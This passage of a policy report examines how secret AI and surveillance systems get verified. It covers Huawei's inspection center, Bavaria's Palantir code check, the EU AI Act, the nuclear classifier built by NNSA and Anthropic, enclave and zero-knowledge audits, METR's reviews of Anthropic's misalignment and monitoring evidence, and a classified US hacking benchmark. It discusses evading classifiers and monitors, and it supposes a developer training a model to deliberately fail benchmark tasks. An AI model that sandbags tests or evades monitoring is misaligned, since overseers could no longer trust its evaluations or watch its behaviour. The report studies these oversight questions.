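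The government had announced in July 2020, after the United States tightened its sanctions against Huawei, that phone companies would have to remove the company's equipment from Britain's 5G networks by 2027. The NCSC worried that the new American rules would prevent it and the center from giving enough assurance about some products. Although ten years of inspection did not make Huawei's equipment acceptable for 5G, they gave the government a good idea of what it could verify, and it acted when it expected to be able to verify less.

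### Why trained models are different

The center inspected network equipment, not AI. Its inspectors could learn a lot by reading code, but they could not read a trained model's parameters that way. The guarded building would therefore need computers powerful enough for inspectors to run and test the model.

It is easier to show that an installed model is the one inspectors examined, because they test the parameters themselves and the installed system runs the same file. There is no translation step like the one that caused so much trouble in Banbury. Inspectors can confirm that the two files match by comparing their cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters even one parameter. They should also take fingerprints of the filters and standing instructions around the model, because these can change its answers too.

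Showing where the parameters came from is much harder. An inspector could in principle repeat the training with the same data, but for a large model this would be extremely expensive. It would probably not produce exactly the same parameters, because training involves random choices and computers can round results differently depending on the order of the calculations. Inspectors could therefore confirm that they had tested the right model, but not that the developer had described its training data honestly.

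Updates are a bigger practical problem. The NCSC wanted the center to inspect every relevant Huawei product at least once every two years. If a vendor updates a model every two weeks, it releases 52 versions in two years, and inspectors on the Huawei schedule might see only one of them. A small amount of extra training can change a model's behavior a lot, so a good result for one version is weak evidence about the next.

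An inspectorate could deal with this by running a set of secret tests on each new version and saving the full inspection for major changes. Someone would have to decide which changes count as major, as the French commission already does for its algorithms. If the vendor runs the model on its own servers, the inspectors also need a way to know which version they are testing. Cryptographic proofs might eventually provide one.

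### Bavaria has Palantir's code checked

Bavaria's police faced a similar question about trust in March 2022, when the state awarded a software contract to Palantir, a company with close ties to American security agencies. In a state government press release (Bayerische Staatsregierung, *Herrmann*, 2022), Interior Minister Joachim Herrmann promised that an independent German research institute would check all of the source code before the police used the software.

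The system is called VeRA, a German abbreviation for "cross-procedural research and analysis". It is a version of Gotham, a Palantir product that police in Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia also use. VeRA combines records from separate police databases, such as case files and lists of wanted people, and shows connections between them. An officer investigating a burglary might find that a phone number in the file also appears in an older case.

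Two Green members of the state parliament asked the government for details in March 2022. *Offene Fragen nach dem Zuschlag für neues Recherche- und Analysesystem* (Adjei and Schulze, 2022) contains the questions and answers. The contract was worth about €5 million a year for five years. According to the government, VeRA did not use machine learning or draw its own conclusions. It combined data by rules police analysts had set and logged every step.

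The two lawmakers also asked how the state would make sure that the inspected source code matched the installed program, a problem the inspectors in Banbury were also struggling with. The government had no real solution. It replied that this was largely a matter for the institute, which could read the code and would look into testing the installed software in a laboratory. When asked whether the institute would repeat the full check after every update, the government said that its contract with Palantir allowed regular checks and that any further checks would depend on the results of the first.

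Bavaria had other protections besides the code check. Palantir's staff could work on the system only on police premises, after vetting and with a police escort, and could not connect to it remotely. The police also isolated VeRA from their other systems and monitored it. If Palantir broke its promise not to spy, the state could end the contract immediately. These measures may protect the data better than the code check does, because they also apply to versions that nobody has inspected, and a program that secretly copies data still needs a way to send it out of the building.

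### A security check, not a legal one

The Fraunhofer Institute for Secure Information Technology carried out the inspection, looking for malware, backdoors and hidden ways for data to leave the system. The institute was independent of Palantir and had the right skills for this task. But the inspection did not cover whether the police could lawfully combine the data or whether the system would treat people fairly.

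The public learned the result mainly from the people who wanted to use the software. Bavaria's police announced the result in March 2023, and the government had said it would inform the state parliament that month, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Fraunhofer's own report does not appear to be public, so outsiders do not know which version the institute examined, how much of the code it read, or whether it linked that code to the installed program. The institute could probably have published these details without helping an attacker, as Britain's Oversight Board did every year for Huawei.

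Herrmann later claimed more for the inspection than it could have shown. The Bayerische Staatsregierung quoted him as saying it had proved that the software fully respected IT security and data protection. A code check can support the claim about security, at least for the version the institute saw, but data protection also depends on how the police use the software. Suppose the phone number in the burglary file belongs to a witness, and VeRA connects her to a suspect in another case. Even if the program works as intended and no data leaves the building, the police may be breaking the law by using her number this way.

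The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights group, made this kind of objection in a constitutional complaint against the Bavarian police. heise online's *Constitutional complaint against Palantir deployment in Bavaria* reports that the group objects to searches through huge amounts of data, and that the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association, supports the complaint. Germany's Constitutional Court had already ruled in February 2023 that the police may analyze data automatically, but only within certain limits. Bavaria then changed its police law to give VeRA a legal basis.

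Politicians mostly justify the software as a tool against threats such as terrorism. Bavaria's police used it almost a hundred times between September 2024 and mid-May 2025, but heise online's *Palantir* found property crimes among the cases. No one could have predicted this from the code inspection, because the police chose the cases.

Many detectives see the inspection as a reason to use the software more widely. The federal interior minister had stopped plans to introduce it nationally. In April 2024 Dirk Peglow, the head of the detectives' union BDK, told a committee of the federal parliament that the decision was astonishing and had serious effects on the police's ability to analyze data. According to BDK (2024), the Fraunhofer check made the decision even harder to understand. The union has a point if the minister's main worry was that data would leak to the United States, but the check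 doesn't address the civil-rights group's objection.

Neighboring Baden-Württemberg has also bought Palantir's software. In a parliamentary question, members of its Landtag asked how the state would make sure that data did not start leaking after the first update, when the inspected version would no longer be in use.

### What the EU AI Act leaves out

The EU AI Act could make inspections of police systems more regular. But Article 2(3) exempts the most secret systems, those that a state uses exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whether an agency or a private contractor runs them.

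Because of the word "exclusively," the act will cover a police force's use of a face-recognition program but not an intelligence service's use of the same program. The French surveillance algorithms could be a difficult case, because the services may now use them against organized crime as well as terrorism. The EU's Court of Justice has held that even very serious crime is not the same as a threat to national security. France could still argue that its services' work is outside the act, or that fixed rules do not count as AI.

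Bavaria could make a similar argument about VeRA. The act defines AI as systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and it is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. If the government's 2022 description is still accurate, the act may not apply to VeRA, even though the software can have serious consequences for the people it connects to a crime.

Developers of AI systems that the act classes as high-risk have to keep technical documentation and register the systems in an EU database. The category includes many tools that police and migration authorities use, such as software that assesses the reliability of evidence or the risk that a migrant poses. Most of the database will be public, but under Article 49(4), police, migration, asylum and border systems go into a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national regulators can access.

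Even regulators will find less in this non-public section of the database than the public will find about other systems. The entry for a police system gives its name and purpose but doesn't describe its input data or how it works. The police also don't have to include a summary of their assessment of its effects on fundamental rights. Criminals might adapt if they knew what data a system used, as the Dutch government feared with SyRI. That is some reason to withhold the description of the input data from the public, but it doesn't justify leaving it out of a section the public cannot open.

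### Files that stay with the police

Regulators can get more from the technical documentation, which must describe the system's design, training data and test results. Under Article 78, if police, immigration or asylum authorities develop a high-risk system themselves, or have one built and then run it under their own name, the documentation must stay on their premises. Regulators can demand immediate access to it or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read it.

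This resembles the arrangement in Banbury, but the inspectors start with documents rather than code. A regulator can ask for the source code only if it needs it to judge whether the system complies with the act and other tests and checks have failed to settle the question. This limit protects trade secrets and will often do no harm, but Huawei's worst problems were in its code, not its documents. Regulators also have a right to the training and test data, which may be more useful than the source code for a learned model.

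The regulator has to be a data protection authority or a body with similar guarantees of independence. This is better than GCHQ's position in Britain, where the agency helped run the scheme it was judging. But the regulator also needs cleared staff, and the government usually grants clearances, so it could delay an inspection without refusing it by vetting staff slowly. Data protection authorities will also have to find people who understand machine learning and can pass the vetting. The center in Banbury had trouble recruiting from the small group of people with both the skills and the clearance, even with Huawei paying their salaries.

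The act also does not require an inspection before most police systems go into use. The developer usually checks its own system and declares that it complies. Some biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessment first, which the regulator carries out for police and migration authorities. The regulator might not inspect other systems until someone complains or something goes wrong.

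None of this has been tested yet. Article 78 has applied since August 2, 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. In 2026 the EU postponed them to December 2, 2027 for police and migration systems and the other uses the act lists as high-risk. Public authorities have until August 2, 2030 to bring their older systems into line, and the deadline for the AI in the EU's large migration and border databases is the end of that year. Until these duties apply, the authorities do not have to write the documentation a regulator would inspect, and no regulator appears to have made such an inspection.

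## Testing when each side has secrets: nuclear questions, sealed hardware and redacted reports

The inspectors in Banbury could read Huawei's code because they worked for the company. A test is harder to arrange when both sides have secrets. A government may want to know whether a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) could help someone build a nuclear weapon. It will not show the developer its best questions, because they might reveal what the government knows and the developer could train the model to pass. The developer will not hand over the model, because anyone who copies the parameters has the product. Outsiders who see neither the questions nor the model still want to know whether to trust the result. The NSA's secret benchmark for frontier models raises the same difficulty.

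### From nuclear secrets to a list of warning signs

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, began testing the AI company Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024. Its staff did red teaming, trying to make Claude give dangerous answers. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment. The agency's experts could presumably ask about classified matters there without Anthropic seeing the exchanges.

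This told NNSA what Claude knew, but Anthropic could not fix problems it was not allowed to hear about. After a year of red teaming, the two began building a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into concerning and harmless ones. NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators for telling weapons development apart from ordinary talk about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff then turned the list into the classifier.

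A bank with one weak vault wall could use the same method. Without telling its guards about the wall, it could ask them to report any visitor who asks about building plans, drilling or shift changes. A guard who leaked the list would reveal little, because most of the topics have nothing to do with the wall. But the more topics the bank adds as cover, the more innocent visitors the guards will report. And if the bank leaves out the most telling topic because naming it would reveal too much, the guards will miss a burglar who asks about it.

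Anthropic, for its part, did not want to show NNSA its users' conversations, so it used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones, some concerning and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the agency, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

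### What the 94.8 percent leaves out

Anthropic reported that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts in this test and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2 percent of its labels were correct. From these figures one can work out roughly how many harmless prompts there were. The only errors were the missed 5.2 percent of harmful prompts, so if *h* is the share of prompts that were harmful:

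0.052 × *h* = 1 − 0.962 = 0.038, which gives *h* ≈ 0.73

Nearly three quarters of the prompts were therefore harmful, so a test with a little over 300 prompts would have had only about 80 harmless ones. Even with no false alarms on those 80, the real false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If Claude's users had 100,000 harmless conversations about nuclear topics in a month, the classifier could wrongly flag up to 3,700 of them. Few users want to build a bomb, so most alerts could be wrong even at a much lower rate, as with the invented French algorithm.

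The classifier raised some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a percentage of real traffic. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running and so had not written their prompts with it in mind. That is encouraging, but the company gave no detection rate for real traffic.

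A deeper weakness of the test's detection rate is that both the classifier and the test prompts came from material NNSA was willing to share. If NNSA's list left out one route to a weapon, the test prompts probably left it out too, and the omission would not lower the classifier's score. The agency could measure this gap by running the classifier on classified prompts inside its own building and releasing only the percentage it caught, but Anthropic's account contains no such figure. The results also don't show how well the classifier detects questions from someone who knows it exists and words each one to get past it.

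NNSA is independent of Anthropic and knows more about nuclear weapons than almost anyone else. But it helped build the classifier, so its check was part of a joint project and not an independent audit. The project produced a working safeguard, and Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

### Committing to a log

Cryptography offers ways to prove something about a secret without revealing it, and the simplest is a commitment. Suppose a welfare agency keeps a confidential log of its model's decisions. Every night, it adds a long random number to each new entry and publishes a cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, of the two together. Nobody can turn the fingerprint back into the entry. If the agency left out the random number, an outsider could compute the fingerprint of "refused" with every citizen number in the country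 and look for matches. If the agency later changes an entry, it will no longer match the published fingerprint.

A year later, an auditor picks 300 entries at random. The agency hands over those entries with their random numbers, and the auditor recomputes the fingerprints. The rest of the log stays secret. If the agency has altered 1 percent of the entries since it published the fingerprints, the auditor's chance of picking at least one of them is:

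1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

This works almost equally well for a log with a hundred thousand entries and one with ten million, but it works much less well for rare changes. If the agency altered only 0.1 percent of the entries, the chance of detection falls to 26 percent, and the auditor would need to check about 3,000 entries to restore it to 95 percent. An official who altered a single entry to cover up a scandal would almost certainly go undetected. The auditor also has to count a "lost" entry as altered, since the agency could otherwise claim to have lost the entries it changed.

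A commitment fixes what the agency wrote down, so an entry that was false when the agency wrote it will still pass the check. A decision that never went into the log has no fingerprint, so the auditor will not find it even by checking every entry. To find missing decisions, the auditor has to start with records from outside the log, for example by taking 300 people who received a refusal letter and looking for them in the log. The Dutch SyRI system sent no letters to the people it flagged. An auditor there could have started from the inspectors' own visit records, but these would have left out anyone the system flagged but no inspector visited.

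### Locking the model and the questions in the same chip

To run a secret test on a secret model, the two sides could use a trusted execution environment, or enclave. This is a sealed part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts, so that even the computer's owner cannot read it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit that works like this:

1. The chip loads a publicly known program into the enclave and takes its fingerprint. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract from the hardware. This signed statement is called remote attestation.
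2. The developer and the auditor each check the signature and make sure that the fingerprint belongs to the program they agreed on. The developer then encrypts the model, and the auditor the test questions, so that only the enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases one overall score.
4. The chip signs a second statement, which ties the score to the fingerprints of the model and the test, and the enclave publishes it in a public register.
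5. When users later talk to the model, another enclave first checks that it has loaded the model with the same fingerprint.

The last step answers the question that Huawei's inspectors struggled with, whether the inspected version is the one in use.

The enclave releases only one score because a dishonest auditor could otherwise write a test program that hides the model in the answers. A score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry only about ten bits of information, a tiny amount compared with billions of parameters. However, the auditor can't see the answers either, so if the model fails an important question in a strange way, nobody can look at what it wrote and ask a follow-up.

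Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three standard tests on a small version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta. The enclaves could not use graphics chips, so the model produced only 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip without an enclave. Generating 100,000 tokens would therefore take about 15 hours instead of 8 minutes. At the paper's prices, those tokens would cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics chip, a factor of about 48. The paper reports a factor of 21.7 because it compares ordinary processors with graphics chips and leaves out the enclave, which roughly doubles the cost again.

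A factor of 48 is tolerable for an audit that happens a few times a year. A bigger problem is that the enclave had too little memory for the full model, so the researchers compressed it. The compressed model scored 51.4 percent on a general-knowledge test and the full model scored 58.9 percent, although part of the gap came from differences in other settings. The enclave can prove that it made the compressed model from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. A test of dangerous knowledge could therefore understate what the full model knows, because the compressed model may fail questions that the full model would have answered.

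The researchers expect enclaves on graphics chips to reduce the overhead to as little as a factor of five. Such chips existed in 2025, but several could not yet be combined into one enclave, which the largest models would need. OpenMined, a group that develops privacy software, had used enclaves for an evaluation in 2023, but Schnabl and colleagues thought its approach lacked generality and reproducibility.

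### Who has to trust the chip

The design is meant to withstand attackers who intercept traffic, take snapshots of the computer's memory or restore the machine to an earlier state. It does not stop an attacker from blocking the test. Both sides also have to trust Amazon, which makes the sealed hardware.

That is a lot to ask, given the attacks on various enclaves that Schnabl and colleagues cite. Researchers observed patterns in the encrypted memory (2021), sent the processor malicious interruptions (2024), and gave it false information about where its memory was (2025). An attestation identifies the software version, so users can refuse a version once it is known to be vulnerable, which protects later audits but not secrets that have already leaked.

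The two sides could also run the same audit on hardware from several makers and decide later whose attestation to believe. The result would be harder to forge, but one broken enclave would be enough to leak the model or the questions. For classified questions this looks like a bad trade, because an agency can repeat a test if the score was forged but cannot undo a leak. The agency would do better to put one machine in a building it guards itself. That would increase the risk to the developer, since the agency's technicians would have unlimited time to try to open the enclave.

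### Proving which model gave the answer

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and it does not depend on a trusted chip. A developer could publish a cryptographic commitment to its model, then later prove that the same model produced a certain answer to a certain prompt, without showing the checker the model's parameters.

Random checks let a checker verify a calculation without repeating most of the work. Most of a language model's computation consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. A checker who has the result can instead multiply both sides of the equation by one random list of 1,000 numbers. This takes about three million multiplications, and if the result is wrong, the two sides will almost certainly differ.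 Proof systems build on random checks of this kind and mask the numbers, so that the checker learns only that they match. In many of these systems, the developer has to derive the random numbers from a fingerprint of its own work, so it can't know them until the work is fixed.

This was long impractical for large models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes a version of a DeepSeek model whose answers can be verified without exposing its parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype the company built with researchers at two universities and the firm StarkWare. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token.

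Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that committing to the model takes about 39 minutes and is enough for roughly 16 million requests. After that, one graphics chip proves about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes about 17 seconds to verify. The computing overhead was about 72 times compared with running the same model normally, and 94 times under the heaviest load.

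With that overhead, nobody will prove every answer, but an auditor needs only a random sample. Suppose the auditor picks 300 of last month's answers, each from a request of 1,024 tokens, and asks the developer to prove them. One chip could produce the proofs in about 47 minutes, and the auditor could check them in an hour and a half. If the developer had secretly used a cheaper model for 1 percent of its answers, the auditor would again have a 95 percent chance of catching it. This assumes that the developer could not predict which answers the auditor would pick, and that its ordinary servers calculate exactly as the prover does.

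The FlashProve team proved the protocol's security properties with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code describe the same system, and someone has to compare them by hand. Nobody has formally verified the program that generates FlashProve's proofs. A fault in that program could leak the secret parameters, but it could not make FlashProve's checking program accept a false proof if the checking program is sound.

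FlashProve could assure a nuclear agency that the model the agency tested in its own building is the model the public uses. Its main limitation for the agency is that the developer sees the prompts. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) takes methods that hide the prompt from whoever runs the model and uses them to verify the answer as well. The verification adds little computation only for someone who already uses such a method, and the paper's two protocols offer different levels of guarantee.

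Proving that an answer came from the right model also does not show that the answer is good. To find out whether the developer's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model, an auditor has to read internal documents and question staff, which no proof system can do.

### A reviewer who reads the withheld passages

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed risk reports in which Anthropic makes its case about how dangerous its models are, with access to material that the public does not get. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without the redactions, so the reviewers could also comment on what it had removed. For a March 2026 review, METR (2026) received a version of another report that included five passages withheld from the public.

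In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of models that automate AI research. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) is the clearest example of how a reviewer can report on evidence that nobody else may see. It examines Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

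They thought the company was probably right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do great harm. The safeguards and alignment training had not persuaded them, and they thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment. They also wrote that examples in the withheld material had led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

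That last statement is very useful to a reader who has only the public version, because it gives them reason to trust the monitoring less without revealing any of the examples. Anthropic withheld such details for a good reason. It wanted to keep specific weaknesses in its monitoring out of search engines and training data, where a future model could learn how to avoid being watched.

### When most of the key evidence is missing

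The October reviewers worked under older terms. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive.

The first major result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have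 been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. This is a different reason from keeping monitoring weaknesses secret, and it protects the company's business and possibly the public. The agreement let METR disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

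On the same day, METR published a second review, about the August risk report's section on automated research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

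Outsiders could not have noticed how the public and private versions of that report differed. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic told the public AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below 2 and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding 2 overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording was not false, but readers would hardly have guessed from it how close the company was to a factor of 2.

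A reviewer's judgment is still weaker than evidence everyone can see. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about them. Another expert might have read the same documents and reached a different figure, and the public could not tell which figure was right. A second review team with the same access would help more than a longer public report from the first team.

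Government auditors could copy METR's practice of explaining how redactions affect its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a statement that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. The public summary of the inspectors general's evaluation of AI at the NSA has no such statement. The inspectors could have said whether the classified evidence made them more or less confident in the agency's documentation, which seems unlikely to have helped a foreign spy.

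### Access that the company can take back

Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment for the eleven-week assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly to analyze data.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties that close would have to withdraw from the audit. Gyges also considers METR's staff too small for the job and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

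The reviews that METR published after this criticism are some evidence against the worst suspicions, since a reviewer who wanted to please Anthropic would not have written that its monitoring looked weaker from the inside. But friendly reviewers may fail to ask awkward questions, and the published findings cannot rule that out. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. METR sees Anthropic's files because Anthropic lets it, whereas an inspector general or France's surveillance commission has a legal right to see an agency's files, which the agency cannot withdraw after an unpleasant report.

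## Secret government tests of frontier models: the June 2026 US order

On June 2, 2026, President Trump ordered US security agencies to create a classified benchmark (a set of tasks with a scoring rule) for frontier models' hacking ability, and to arrange early access to the most capable models. Almost nobody outside the government may see the test it is building, whereas readers of METR's reviews of Anthropic at least knew what METR had set out to check. The administration has also refused to publish the terms on which companies take part, so the public does not know which models the agencies have tested or how.

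### What section 3 orders

Trump signed the order less than two weeks after he postponed a White House ceremony out of concern that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, O'Brien reported for the Associated Press. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, 60 days to complete two tasks.

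The first was to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, with a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. "Such a determination" could mean setting the threshold or deciding whether each model meets it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) takes the phrase to cover both, which would let one official set the threshold and then apply it. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate".

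The second task was to design a voluntary framework with the developers. A developer can ask whether a model still in development would be covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. It can also help officials choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so that they can, for example, find weaknesses in power grids or banks before attackers do. Under the order, the 30 days come before release to the other trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer, though press accounts often describe the period as a review before public release.

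While it has the model, the government must meet requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, all of which protect the developer. Nobody has to publish anything about the test.

Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, so on paper a developer can decline to take part.

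### How voluntary the tests are

By the time the framework was ready, the government had already held back models by other means. In June it placed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market, and then worked with the company to improve their security (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). At the end of that month, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners at the government's request. Officials approved the partners one by one, according to a Chinese business news report (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). In the same report, Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that a company has no room to refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk. The Center for American Progress' *The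 Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) likewise calls the framework "voluntary" in name only.

The order creates no license, but the critics have a point, because a developer that has watched the government pull a rival's product has a strong reason to volunteer. That makes the secret threshold more important to check, since crossing it may help decide when a product reaches its customers, rather than lead only to an optional conversation.

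### A framework without a public text

On August 3 the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, and policymakers had expected to see details, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). An official replied that the administration was not "going to broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified. Representatives of more than a dozen companies reviewed the text at the White House the next day. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision to withhold it from everyone else "baffling", Forlini reported.

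The public knows some of the framework's contents because people briefed on the meetings talked to reporters. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. During the review, the government must store the models in high-security environments, restrict which employees can use them and keep detailed logs of access. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant to the finished product but leaves companies less time to fix any problems the testers find.

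The framework excludes open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told the companies they were considering adding these models. The administration has not publicly explained the exclusion, and it seems backwards for this kind of test. If a closed model turns out to be dangerously good at hacking, its developer can add filters or withdraw it. Testing before release would matter more for an open model, because nobody can recall it once people have copied it.

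Secrecy may also reduce participation. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that companies that missed the briefings might stay out because they know too little about the process. Tucker's *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (2026) reported that lawmakers criticized the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc" while it was working with companies on secret safety measures. Five Democratic senators asked the White House what criteria it used to evaluate models.

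The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, was the main federal body for testing frontier models and had published more than 40 evaluations. Officials then told it to stop publishing evaluations until the administration had carried out the June order, according to The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026).

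### Sixty withheld pages

The nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a freedom-of-information request on August 7 and sued on September 1. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, and which customers get them first, without oversight from Congress or outside experts. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organizations from the left and the right also asked for the framework.

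The government soon handed over 132 pages of records, but they revealed the framework only "very partly", in the words of Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. In September the two sides agreed to narrow the request. On October 30 the government nevertheless withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that the government had to supply:

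| Record | Date | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | July 31 | 7 | 1 (classified), 3 (another secrecy law), 5 (internal deliberation and legal advice) |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | May 24 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | June 25 to September 17 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential business information) |

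The claim that the framework is classified is surprising after the White House official's remark in August. Officials may have classified it from the start or later. Executive Order 13526 allows them to classify documents after someone has requested them, but only individually and under the direction of a senior official. No court appears to have ruled on the claim yet.

The case for withholding the partners' names is stronger. The government argues that the names come from the companies' confidential customer lists, and a thief could also use a list of firms with early access to a powerful hacking tool to work out where to steal it.

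In late August, officials would not say whether companies had begun supplying models through the program, but the index shows that the government was already approving early users of at least one "covered model" in June, under rules it had not finished writing. The messages in the index identified partners cleared for early access to such a model, and the first was sent more than a month before the date on the framework.

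### Why a hacking test might need to be secret

A realistic hacking test may contain an unfixed flaw in common software or copy the layout of a real military network. Publishing the test would give attackers instructions. It could also reveal which methods the NSA knows about and, by omission, which it doesn't.

As with the nuclear questions, a developer could also train its model on the test, here to lower its score. Suppose the benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 60, and a new model can solve 70. A developer that knew the tasks could train the model to fail 15 of those 70. The model would score 55 and avoid designation, but it could still use the same skills against real software.

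Keeping the exact threshold secret has a smaller benefit, because a developer who knew it could stop improving a model's hacking skills just below the threshold. Stopping there might even be a good outcome. Companies also want to know early whether a model will be covered so they can plan its release.

These arguments justify hiding the tasks, but not how many there are, how often the agency repeats them, how much computing it lets a model use, or how human experts did on the same test. Such details affect how far anyone can trust the result. If the threshold is a 50 percent success rate and a model succeeds in 12 of 20 independent attempts, its true rate could be from 36 to 81 percent, at 95 percent confidence. An outsider who knew only the numbers of attempts and successes could see that the designation was very uncertain, and an attacker would learn nothing useful from them.

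The arguments for secrecy are also weaker for the framework than for the benchmark. Publishing a confidentiality clause or a rule about access logs would not help anyone break into a computer, and the government could black out any sentence that would.

### The tester is also a customer

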